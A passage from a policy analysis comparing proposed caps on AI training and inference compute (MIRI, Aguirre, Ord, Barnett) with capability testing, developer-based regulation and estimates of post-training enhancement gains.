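MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Companies have trained many models above that level without causing a catastrophe, and MIRI agreed in its post that the best models at the time were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. So a cap near the frontier would seem to prevent the same disasters while restricting AI development less.

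MIRI replies that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a dangerous model. Scaling laws are little help, because they assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. It also notes that AI companies could no longer rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons.

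The reply also depends on timing, since the team imagined that the agreement would take effect one or two years after it wrote the post. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a 10^24 FLOP run would by then produce a model as capable as one that took 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP with the older methods. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. On these assumptions, the cap is less strict than it looks, because it allows new models about as strong as the near-frontier models of 2025.

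The argument from timing supports a specific reduction, but the argument from uncertainty supports caution in general and would justify a cap of 10^23 or 10^25 about as well as one of 10^24. MIRI says it is not tied to its numbers, and it gives the least support for the 10^23 limit on post-training. In its post, MIRI explains how it chose 10^24 and 10^22 but says little about why post-training should stop at a tenth of the cap. The notes to the draft explain only why old models need a limit at all.

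The burden on ordinary users would probably be small. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 run costs around a million dollars, so a post-training run at the limit would cost roughly $100,000, which is more than most companies would need to spend to adapt a model to their own work. The agency could also make exceptions for safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

Scher and colleagues kept 10^24 and 10^22 in the 2026 conference version of their paper, and MIRI repeated all three thresholds in its summary that May. But the estimates of progress have widened. In August, Barnett cited a range in which the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 per year. At the top of that range, a 10^24 run would after one year match a 6 × 10^25 run using the older methods, well above the 10^25 that GPT-4 was the first to pass. Barnett accepts that the cap would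 have to fall if developers could train catastrophically dangerous models below it.

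## The case for limiting inference as well

MIRI's three thresholds restrict training but leave people free to use as much compute as they like on each answer. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would limit this too. He wants to prevent a runaway, in which AI systems improve themselves until nobody can control them, and he asks governments to impose two hard limits:

- No more than 10^27 FLOP in total may go into any output of an AI model.
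- No system may produce outputs at a rate above 10^20 FLOP/s.

Aguirre's second limit, 10^20 FLOP/s, is the speed of about 101,000 H100s working on one system. A system running at that speed would use 10^27 FLOP in about 116 days. Developers would also have to report any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s (roughly 1,000 H100s). Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only Aguirre's and Miotti's include a hard limit on speed. Miotti's is ten times lower, at 10^19 FLOP/s.

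Aguirre's cap on total compute, 10^27 FLOP, is a thousand times higher than MIRI's cap on training. No AI system had used that much when he wrote in March 2025, and he would let governments raise or lower the cap. He concedes that unless such limits are quite low, they probably won't prevent AI powerful enough to cause serious disruption. He would deal with those systems through strict legal liability and licensing.

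Aguirre's estimates of the compute needed to match human speed help explain what a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s allows. The original GPT-4 needed about 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP per token, so a few times 10^15 FLOP/s was enough for it to produce text as fast as a person thinks. Models that reason at length need far more. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in a test called ARC-AGI, which competent people solve in 10 to 100 seconds. To match their speed, o3 would have needed roughly 10^20 FLOP/s. But a fixed limit becomes more permissive as models become more efficient. Aguirre cites a later model, comparable to GPT-4, that could match human text speed with as little as 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, about a tenth of what GPT-4 needed.

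### Counting everything behind an answer

Aguirre's cap covers the compute behind an output, so a regulator has to work backwards from the output to find where that compute begins. The compute causal graph of an output is the set of all computations that could have changed the output if their results had been different. It includes the model's own inference, the computation that prepared its input, and all the training and data preparation behind the model. If part of the input or training data came from another AI model, the regulator adds that model's graph, and so on back through any earlier models. The tracing stops wherever a human has significantly changed the material. If it is unclear whether an earlier computation had an effect, the regulator assumes it did.

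Aguirre defines three quantities from this graph. Training Compute is all the compute in a model's graph. Output Compute is all the compute in the graph of one output, including the Training Compute of every model that contributed to it. The Inference Compute Rate is the compute used to produce the next output, divided by the time since the last one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer trains a base model on human-written text with 10^26 FLOP. The base model then writes a synthetic dataset of a trillion tokens, using 10^12 FLOP for each, or 10^24 FLOP altogether. The developer trains a final model from scratch on this dataset with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The final model's Training Compute is

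*10^26 + 10^24 + 5 × 10^25 = 1.51 × 10^26 FLOP*

Under the European Commission's rules, which leave out the teacher's training, the total would be only 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a user then asks the final model a question, and the model uses 10^17 FLOP over 100 seconds to answer it. The Output Compute is still about 1.51 × 10^26 FLOP, since the answer adds less than a billionth of that. The Inference Compute Rate is 10^15 FLOP/s, about the speed of one H100.

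The total can change a lot when one model's output becomes another's input. If another company's model, with a Training Compute of 9 × 10^26 FLOP, reads this answer and writes a report from it, the report's Output Compute is about 1.05 × 10^27. The report is therefore illegal, even though each model is legal by itself. If the base model checked the answer instead, the total would barely change, because its training is already in the graph and each computation is counted only once.

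This count is much stricter than the Commission's, and it includes distillation without a special rule. But the human cut-off is a weak point. If a person edits the synthetic dataset heavily enough, the base model drops out of the graph and the final model's total falls to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Aguirre doesn't define how much editing is enough. He also leaves out trial models that a developer discards "on the basis of human judgment". If a program chose the best of five models, the other four would seem to belong in the graph, because a different score for any of them could have changed the choice. A developer could exclude them by having an employee choose instead.

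For a single model answering ordinary questions, Output Compute and Training Compute are almost equal, and Aguirre applies the 10^27 figure to training in his appendices. The cap on total compute is therefore mainly a cap on training that counts compute thoroughly, and the speed limit is the main restriction on inference.

### Why a training cap may not hold

The argument for restricting inference, which Ord makes in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought edition, 2025), is that people can make a model more capable after training ends by using more compute to run it. A company could run a model that complies with the training cap as usual for its customers, and use 100,000 times as much compute on a handful of important problems. The gain would vary greatly between tasks, and some methods stop improving long before that point. But negotiators who chose a cap by looking at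 ordinary use would not have seen what the model could do with that much compute.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement relies on capability continuing to come mainly from large training runs, and that reasoning models are an early sign that this may be changing. They think the agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon. But if a trained system could cause a catastrophe through inference, they say, governments would have to control both training and inference, and the inference controls would be more invasive. They would say the same of a system that could do much of the work of AI research, since it might find algorithms efficient enough to make up for limits on hardware.

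Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could, as it is or after modification, cause catastrophic harm directly or substantially help to develop a system that can. Training such a model might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it could take only a few. A government could not undo the training by deleting the model, because the largest open models take up only about one terabyte and a state could not prove to its rivals that it had kept no copy. Barnett's plan would not restrict inference on today's models because he thinks none of them is catastrophically dangerous. If such a model appeared, governments would have to monitor even small clusters, and either detect forbidden uses or make sure that chips ran only approved models. He thinks this could be prohibitively difficult, so he advises against training such a model at all.

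Ord and Barnett worry about different situations, and Aguirre's speed limit would help with only one of them. Some models may be safe in ordinary use and dangerous only with an enormous amount of inference, and limiting inference could keep those safe. But a model that is dangerous on a few chips needs perhaps 10^16 FLOP/s, ten thousand times less than Aguirre allows, so a government would have to control who could run it at all.

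### Compute per task, speed and total compute

A limit on inference could restrict the compute used for one task, the speed of one system, or the total compute used by all copies of a model. Each kind of limit would address a different risk.

Limiting compute per task would address Ord's worry most directly, but the amounts involved can be small. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses about 10^11 FLOP per token, or 10^14 for a 1,000-token answer. The 10,000-fold increase in Ord's illustration would raise that to 10^18 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in about 17 minutes. Aguirre's cap on total compute is a billion times higher. A useful per-task limit would have to be far lower than his cap and apply to individual chips.

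Barnett suggests that dangerous amounts of inference may be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor, but this depends on the task. By Aguirre's estimate, o3 would have needed between 17 hours and a week for a single ARC-AGI puzzle on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored. A project with thousands of steps of that size would need a large cluster, but a single hard question would not.

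Limiting the speed of one system is meant to keep people in control of it. Aguirre gives the example of a chief executive whose entire company works at a hundred times her speed. Even if everyone wanted to obey her, she couldn't follow their work well enough to direct them. A speed limit would also slow a system that was trying to improve itself, and give people time to notice. It does little to limit compute per task, because a user can wait. A system running at 10^20 FLOP/s would need less than three hours to spend 10^24 FLOP on one problem, as much as MIRI would allow for training an entire model. The limit also doesn't restrict how the system uses its speed. With the more efficient model that Aguirre cites, it could produce more than 300,000 streams of text at human pace, or fewer streams that ran faster.

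Limiting **total compute** across all copies would address the scale of AI's effects, such as the number of jobs or amount of research it does. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chips used to train a frontier model could then run millions of copies of it. Neither of Aguirre's caps restricts the number of copies. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If each were as fast as an H100, they could run about 200 separate systems at Aguirre's speed limit.

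How much a limit on total compute would slow AI research depends on how much extra compute speeds it up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models companies that divide their compute between serving customers, improving capabilities and safety research. It assumes that the pace of capability research rises with the square root of the compute used for it. A limit that cut this compute to a quarter would only halve the pace. A limit on the total alone might not slow capability research at all, because a company could cut the compute it uses to serve customers instead.

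### Objections to limiting inference

The most obvious objection to limiting inference is that it would burden ordinary users. Aguirre replies that his rules would directly affect only a few large companies. A normal conversation with a chatbot uses a tiny fraction of 10^20 FLOP/s, and he thinks the authorities could rely on usage reports from the chips without seeing anyone's data or models. This is a good defense of a high limit on computing speed, but not of a limit on compute per task. Enforcing a per-task limit would require adding up the compute behind individual requests, and *Beyond Training* warns that monitoring each query affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not. A per-task limit would also most affect work that benefits from long reasoning, such as mathematics and programming, where most users have harmless reasons for wanting a better answer.

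It is also hard to say what counts as one system. Under Aguirre's definitions, two computations belong together if they affect the same output. Two customers' conversations would therefore count separately, while a thousand AI agents that exchanged messages would probably count together. But he also suggests approximating a model's rate by the total speed of the cluster that runs it. A company serving millions of customers from a cluster of 200,000 H100s would be running at twice the legal speed by that approximation, even though each conversation would be far below the limit under his definitions.

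A treaty could adopt either version. The cluster version is easier to enforce, since manufacturers could build chips that connect only to an approved list of other chips, but it would restrict popular services that pose no special danger. The causal version is closer to what Aguirre wants to prevent, but it is easier to evade. A user could split a project between several accounts, or have a person rewrite one model's results before passing them to the next. He also doesn't define a single output. If an agent works for a week and delivers one file, its average rate over the week could be legal even if it ran far above the limit for an hour.

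Others may doubt that a limit is necessary, because long reasoning is already expensive. Ord's Forethought essay contains the best version of this argument. If a new model needs 100 times as much inference per task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. The first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers do, which would give researchers and governments time to study them. Stolen or openly published models would also be less dangerous, since whoever ran them would have to pay for the inference.

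High costs restrain mass deployment, which weakens the case for limiting total compute. They are much less of a restraint on a government or wealthy company with one valuable problem to solve, and a per-task limit is meant for that case. The restraint also weakens as prices fall. Aguirre cites a finding that the cost of a given amount of computing performance has dropped by about 30% a year. Distillation also lets developers pay for expensive reasoning once and use it to train a model that is cheap to run, though Aguirre's accounting would at least count the compute used for that reasoning.

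Ord suggests a way to avoid regulating use. The rules could cover every model above a high training threshold, plus any model above a lower one, such as 10^24 FLOP, that had been post-trained to benefit from large amounts of inference. Under a cap, this would mean a lower limit for reasoning models than for others. Inspectors could then check the model before release instead of monitoring each task. Ord warns that such a rule would be more complicated and have fewer clear lines. A developer could also add the missing post-training to an ordinary model later, which takes little compute if someone else has published the method.

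## The case for testing capabilities instead of counting compute

Ord's lower limit for reasoning models would still count operations. Other critics think refining the count won't help, because developers now have too many ways to improve a model that use little or no training compute. They want regulators to test what a system can do, or to regulate the company that builds it. Most of them write about thresholds that trigger duties, so not all of their arguments apply to a cap.

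### Why operations may be the wrong thing to count

Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) made this case shortly before the first reasoning models came out. She points out that small models often beat much larger ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best models with up to 13 billion parameters averaged about 39% at first and 77% two years later. Hooker attributes such gains largely to better data, fine-tuning, tools and other techniques that add little to the FLOP count. But she compares models by parameter count, while training compute also depends on the amount of data, so a small model may have used as much compute as a larger one it beats.

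She also argues that a FLOP count leaves out factors that affect risk. Two models with the same count look equally dangerous even if the developer gave only one of them safety training. And users can give sensitive biological data to a model that accepts very long inputs, even if the model's training data contained none.

Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind updated the argument in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025) by comparing two OpenAI models. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and o1, the company's first reasoning model, scored 77% at its highest setting. They guess that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o with less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. They think that using the same compute for more pre-training would have barely changed the score. Some of the gain came from longer reasoning on each question,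 which a count of training compute leaves out.

They also doubt that governments can fix the problem by updating the number. That would work if better pre-training were the only change, but developers keep adding new stages of training, and nobody understands well how much each stage contributes or how the stages interact. This is a problem for a cap that falls by a fixed factor each year. Drafting a cap is somewhat easier because it needs only an upper estimate of the combined gains, but one unexpected method could still push the gains above that estimate.

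Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, objected in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 newsletter article, that a compute threshold gives AI developers another reason to find more efficient methods. Developers already want to use less compute because it is a cost, whereas banks want to grow even though American banking law regulates them differently as they accumulate capital. Ball cites a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with about an eighteenth of the parameters. He argues that if governments raise a threshold to keep up with the frontier, smaller firms will soon reach the same capabilities below it, and that if governments leave it unchanged, it will eventually cover much of the industry.

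A cap would strengthen this incentive. A company that crosses a threshold can accept the extra duties and keep adding compute, but under a cap, better methods are the main legal route to a stronger model. Scher and colleagues implicitly accept this, since their draft bans research into more efficient training as well as large training runs.

### Testing with a stated inference budget

Under a capability threshold, a rule applies once a model can do a specified task, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Test results depend on how much inference compute the testers use, so Ord suggests that regulators assume a large compute budget. He notes that the EU's AI Act would allow this but California's law would not.

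The most specific proposal comes from Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. He identifies three gaps in current rules and proposes three reforms:

| Gap | What goes wrong | Reform | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold decoupling | A model trained below a threshold matches frontier models by using more inference | Developers declare the largest reasoning budget per call that a customer can set | Signed specifications of the model's interface, and audit logs |
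| Evaluation staleness | Developers test at one inference budget, and customers later use a larger one | Developers test for dangerous capabilities at the largest budget they will offer | Benchmarks at several budgets, up to that maximum |
| Reasoning opacity | Auditors cannot see a closed model's reasoning, and visible reasoning may not show how the model reached its answer | Developers log full reasoning in high-risk uses and give auditors access on request | Disclosure of hidden reasoning, and of training that makes visible reasoning less faithful |

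He illustrates the first gap with DeepSeek-R1, which matched o1's reported performance after about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training, well below the EU's threshold. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because OpenAI has not published o1's training compute and part of R1's ability comes from reinforcement learning. For the second gap, he cites a finding that smaller models with extended reasoning can outperform models fourteen times larger at standard settings.

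Caparelli Piochi thinks all three gaps widen when a model works as an agent. A cybersecurity model might look safe when testers ask it single questions at a standard budget. Once it can run code and search the web, it can map a target, try out attacks and look up newly published vulnerabilities. He adds that total inference compute can then far exceed training compute, which can be true across all of a model's users but is implausible for a single task. A task that takes five hundred calls at 10^17 FLOP each uses 5 × 10^19 FLOP, about a seventy-thousandth of R1's training compute.

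Caparelli Piochi's declared budget applies to one call at a time, so a customer could get around it by asking the same question a thousand times and keeping the best answer. Regulators would do better to base the test budget on the total inference a determined user could afford. No company controls the budget for models with public parameters, and he asks only that their developers disclose it in the documentation. His reforms also miss distillation, because a student model can use what it learned from its teacher without extra inference.

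Hooker proposes that regulators score each year's models on an index of several measures, including compute and tests for the risks that concern them, and audit the top 5–10%. She compares this to the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of the median income and so moves as incomes change. Ranking is a sensible way to allocate a limited number of auditors, but it cannot define a ban. A ban on the top 10% would remove the strongest models every year even if they were harmless, and allow all the others even if they were dangerous. A treaty would need to specify a fixed set of capabilities that no model may have. The Center for Data Innovation proposes something closer to this for American law, with a federal standards body defining frontier models by the capabilities that create the risks.

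### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, reject compute triggers and are wary of capability triggers too. They list questions that regulators would have to answer to count FLOPs. If a run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, does the repeated part count twice? If a model keeps learning after release, does all its use count as training? If a model above the threshold discovers a better design, and the developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold, should the new model be covered too? Aguirre's accounting would probably include the first model's compute in the new model's total, unless people had substantially reworked the design.

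They would avoid these questions by regulating companies instead of models. In their sample wording, the rules apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They expect the list of such companies to change far more slowly than the models. A covered company might have to report regularly on major new capabilities in any of its systems, and report big decisions made in between. The law would not need to define what counts as a new model. It could also cover risks that don't come from any one model, such as the theft of a valuable algorithm or sabotage by an employee. If a company split itself up to stay under the limit, they think courts could treat the parts as one, as they already do in banking and labour law.

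Ord sees another advantage in this approach. A company that uses inference to train ever-stronger models may keep them in-house, where rules that apply only to models on sale don't cover them. A later proposal in Lawfare would subject every frontier developer to an industry body whose rules have the force of law.

A spending trigger is a poor substitute for a cap, though. The highest cap in any of the drafts is 10^27 FLOP, and a run of that size costs about $700 million at the rental price that Heim and Koessler assume. A company that spent little on salaries and experiments could do one such run a year without reaching $1 billion. The trigger would also miss small groups that modify public models. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and they have no good answer for that case. Strict rules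 on using and possessing powerful models might then be necessary, but they think such rules would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international coordination.

### What one developer's tests have shown

Some companies have already tied their own rules to test results. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set a three-month interval between rounds of testing and included a sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin for further growth.

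Anthropic's public log of its policy changes (2026) shows how hard this was in practice. In October 2024, the company extended the interval between tests to six months so that its staff would not have to rush to draw out what a model could do. It admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or prompting the model to reason step by step, though it thought it was unlikely to have badly underestimated its models. It also said that its methods could not give "confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on rough ones.

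Capability tests have remained hard to interpret. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It rewrote its AI safety policy later that month. According to AI News' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, the company acknowledged that key assumptions behind the original policy had not fully held up, and that a "zone of ambiguity" had been a central difficulty.

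The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July. It provides for a safety roadmap, Risk Reports and external review. According to AI News, the reports come out every three to six months. Because they assess risk across all the models Anthropic has deployed, they resemble the company-wide disclosure that Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI considers the reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Rival states would want much stronger assurance than self-reporting provides.

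### Why a test may come too late

Supporters of a cap can accept much of this criticism and still object that a test result comes after training. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves say that dangerous properties are likely to arise during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that some may be indeterminate until training ends.

A late test result does less harm under a rule about safeguards than under a cap on training. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to store or deploy a model that had crossed a threshold once it had put stronger safeguards in place. A cap is meant to prevent anyone from building the model, and Barnett argues that deleting the parameters cannot reliably undo the training.

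Developers could instead pause training at intervals and test the unfinished model. This would prevent a dangerous model only if each test gave reliable warning about the next stretch of training, and Anthropic could not get such warning from its buffer. Gains after pre-training make such warning even harder to get. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4o would have scored 48% on a test, with no sign that a modest amount of further training, with longer reasoning, would raise the score to 77%.

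Hooker reports that scaling laws predict a model's loss much better than its skills, although she notes that code generation has been fairly predictable. Many published laws rest on fewer than 100 data points. She concludes that nobody can justify a particular threshold. A supporter of a cap could reply that, for the same reason, nobody can justify allowing runs far larger than any tried so far.

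This reply has a weakness, because a cap on compute makes sense only if compute indicates capability at least roughly. CSET, in *Regulating the AI Frontier*, describes the correlation as strong for a given type of model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that scaling laws let regulators roughly predict what a training run would produce, but ties this to the period when pre-training drove progress. The parties can rely less on prediction if they set the cap at or below the training compute of models that people have already tested and used. Those models then show what the cap allows, as long as later techniques don't add much beyond what the testers saw.

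Counting compute also gives developers better incentives. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if the law applies only to models with dangerous capabilities, developers have a reason not to look for them. Under a compute cap, a developer gains nothing by not knowing what its model can do. Government testers could look for dangerous capabilities themselves, but they would need access to every unreleased model, including those that a company or state wanted to hide.

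Few of the critics want to abandon compute altogether. Epoch AI and its co-writers accept that developers decide before training roughly how much compute to use, that inspectors can audit it afterwards, and that the most capable models will probably still be among those with the largest budgets. Hooker grants that a FLOP count stays the same on any hardware and that cloud providers could estimate it. Ord wrote in the March 2025 version of *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that a rapid shift to inference at deployment would "derail" governance by training-compute thresholds. By October 2025 he thought the shift need not mean giving up the thresholds, because heavily trained models benefit from extra inference too.

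Supporters of compute limits also make concessions. MIRI admits that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and Heim and Koessler would choose their threshold by looking at finished systems, which is a kind of capability test. *Beyond Training* describes an emerging view in the literature that training-compute thresholds are useful as a pre-screen but insufficient alone. A cap would instead decide which runs may go ahead, and the parties would use tests of legal models at large inference budgets to decide when to lower it. If testers found a dangerous skill in a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, it would be too late to prevent that model, but the parties could still forbid the next run of the same size.

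## How much cheap enhancements add after training

A cap on training compute can allow for cheap enhancements once if their gains level off, but it has to keep falling to offset them if the gains keep growing. Heim and Koessler's tenfold safety buffer would cover a one-off boost of up to that size. But one forecast has the gains growing tenfold a year, which would use up the buffer in twelve months.

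### From a test score to an amount of compute

Davidson and colleagues published the best-known estimates in a survey in December 2023. They searched existing papers on fourteen enhancements for cases where a small model with the enhancement beat a larger model without it, and ran no experiments of their own. A model without the enhancement would need at least as much training compute as the larger model to match the small one, so the ratio of the two models' training compute is a lower bound on the compute-equivalent gain.

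Researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train and Toolformer about 1.5 × 10^22, so the tools improved performance on those tests by at least as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

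Some papers contained no such pair of models, and for those Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from the way scores rise with compute. In one case, researchers had improved a verifier, which is a model that rates candidate answers to mathematics problems, by giving it feedback on every step of the reasoning. The score rose by 8 percentage points. A model with about 200 times as much training compute had scored 20 points higher without the new feedback. If each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, the gain is

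*200^(8/20) ≈ 8*

The survey covers five types of enhancement, and one example of each gives a sense of the costs:

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Running cost (multiple of normal inference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | About 9 or more on several tests | None | Up to 10 |
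| Scaffolding | LATS | Over 10 on short programming problems | None | About 80 |
| Solution selection | Verification | Over 26 on mathematics word problems | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Data generation | Minerva | About 5 on easier tests, over 67 on harder ones | About 10% | 1 |

In chain-of-thought prompting, the user shows the model a few worked solutions, and the model writes out its own steps before answering. LATS is a scaffold that makes a model write several versions of a program, test them, reflect on the failures and try again. With LATS, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, which probably took ten times as much compute to train. In verification, a model writes 100 solutions to each problem and a fine-tuned copy picks the most promising. Minerva's developers fine-tuned Google's PaLM models on scientific papers, after changing the usual data cleaning to keep the mathematical notation.

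In a summary of their survey, Davidson and colleagues reported that post-training enhancements gave gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute for less than 1% of the cost. People still quote this figure, but it describes models from 2020 to 2023, many of which had received little or no post-training. Developers now build many of these enhancements into a model before releasing it, so adding the survey's gains to a current model's score would count some of them twice.

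### Where the conversion breaks down

The estimate for chain of thought depended heavily on which models were used. It came from the PaLM models, and the largest of these was trained on too little data for its size. Its extra compute therefore improved its scores less than it should have, which made the prompt look better by comparison. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with a different family of models, the gain was only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, the larger plain model did worse than the smaller one, so the result was meaningless.

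The same problem affects any test on which extra training compute helps little, because even a modest enhancement then has a large gain. Minerva's fine-tuning had an estimated gain of 1,700 on a set of hard mathematics problems. When the model also wrote many answers and submitted the most common one, the estimate rose to 1.2 million. On easier word problems, the corresponding estimates were 5 and 6. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these figures implausibly high.

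They also suspect that the gains from different enhancements overlap. Few papers test enhancements both separately and together, but AlphaCode, a programming system, provides partial evidence. Its developers added six techniques one after another to a model with a billion parameters, and the share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. Two of the techniques produced most of the rise, and three slightly lowered the score when added.

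For many agents, the gain can't be expressed as an equivalent amount of extra training compute, because a plain model cannot browse the web or run code however much compute went into training it. Much of the recent work on enhancements has gone into scaffolds that add such abilities.

### A forecast of tenfold a year

In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate how quickly the gains grow. They wrote it for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses the risks of frontier models, to learn how much stronger a model would become after someone published or stole its parameters. Negotiators need to know something similar about existing models.

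They started from the gains in Davidson and colleagues' survey, added several more enhancements and dated each one. They then lowered each gain to a guess at its value on an "average task". For example, a web browser gave a gain of a factor of 20 on question answering, but they counted it as 8 because it helps with only some kinds of work.

Next they allowed for overlap by raising each new gain to a power between 0 and 1. Toolformer's average gain was 7, but web browsing and text retrieval already did part of the same job, so they gave it a power of 0.3. This raised the total for tools from 9 to

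*9 × 7^0.3 ≈ 16*

and not to 63, as full multiplication would have done.

They combined the five types in a similar way. They counted the largest total in full, raised the next to the power 0.6, the one after that to 0.6^2, and so on, then multiplied the results. By October 2023, the totals were 169 for data, 161 for solution selection, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. The combined gain was about 45,000, whereas simply multiplying the totals would give more than 800 million.

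The combined gains grow about tenfold a year, based on a line through their values at successive dates. This rate depends heavily on the constant of 0.6, which the paper calls arbitrary. With a constant of 0.3 the gains grow about fourfold a year, and with 0.8 about fortyfold.

They ask readers not to take the number too seriously. Newer enhancements often use more compute, which explains part of the trend. They also probably missed some enhancements, and they guess that the two errors roughly cancel. They expect diminishing returns when people keep improving one fixed model, but their data can't show this because the enhancements came from papers on many different models. They think no enhancement could make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, so the gain for GPT-2 on that task must be below 10,000. Their own formula gives more than four times that limit for an average task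 by late 2023, which suggests that it still allows too little for overlap between enhancements.

They mainly recommended running experiments that keep the model fixed and add enhancements in different combinations. They also advised measuring scores directly and relying less on compute-equivalent gains.

### What scaffolds have added since

In a small experiment, METR (2024), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tested several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks in programming, cybersecurity and research. With a very simple scaffold, the raw pre-trained model succeeded 5% of the time and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded 30% of the time. This gain from OpenAI's post-training was about as large as the gain from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

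METR then added better tools and prompts, and a model that chose the best of eight possible actions at every step. These changes roughly followed a year of METR's progress on scaffolds. The success rate rose to 38%, but this further gain was small enough to be due to chance. Two popular scaffolds of the time did worse than METR's simplest one. METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so its results probably exaggerate the effect of post-training. It could also fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and full access to the parameters might have produced larger gains.

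Newer commercial scaffolds have not clearly outperformed METR's general-purpose scaffolds on METR's tasks. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's scaffolds with these two products, which Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models. It measures time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Across many resamplings of the results, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5% of samples with GPT-5. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the result.

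Scaffolds also seem to matter less for newer models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of the problems, depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 solved between 73.2% and 77.6%. Higher scores leave less room for improvement, but this doesn't fully explain the change, because the best scaffold removed 30% of the failures seen with the worst scaffold for the older model and only 16% for the newer ones. The newer figures also mix two versions of Opus, so scaffolds may account for only part of that 16%.

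Other tests had different results. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested three scaffolds with five models on questions that take several steps of research to answer. The experiment began with a prediction that scaffolds would matter less for the most capable models. According to *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), scaffolds changed a model's score by up to 28 points, and on the harder questions the most capable model gained the most. The same paper cites a study of ten models in which more capable models benefited less on software repairs and more on open-ended programming.

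The measured effect of a scaffold can vary between tests, even with the same model. Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 no clear advantage on METR's tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a 9.5-point difference between Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a standard scaffold. The six leading models differed by only 4.9 points when they all used the standard scaffold. METR notes that its tasks run without a human user, while people usually check in on Claude Code as it works. That may explain the conflicting results, but neither test gives a negotiator a general figure for how much scaffolds add.

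In some tests, enhancements mainly affect how many tokens or how much time a model uses. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models with three scaffolds on 642 tasks. One model, Kimi K3, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking work, likewise found modest differences in quality and large ones in running time. Halving token use lets a user with a fixed token budget make twice as many attempts, but it doesn't make the model more capable.

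Adding more parts to a scaffold can even lower performance. *Harness Engineering* (2026) cites an experiment in which long-term memory raised the score by 5.6 points and better tools raised it by 3.3, while changing only the system prompt lowered it by 2.3. The paper hypothesizes that returns diminish as scaffolds become more complex.

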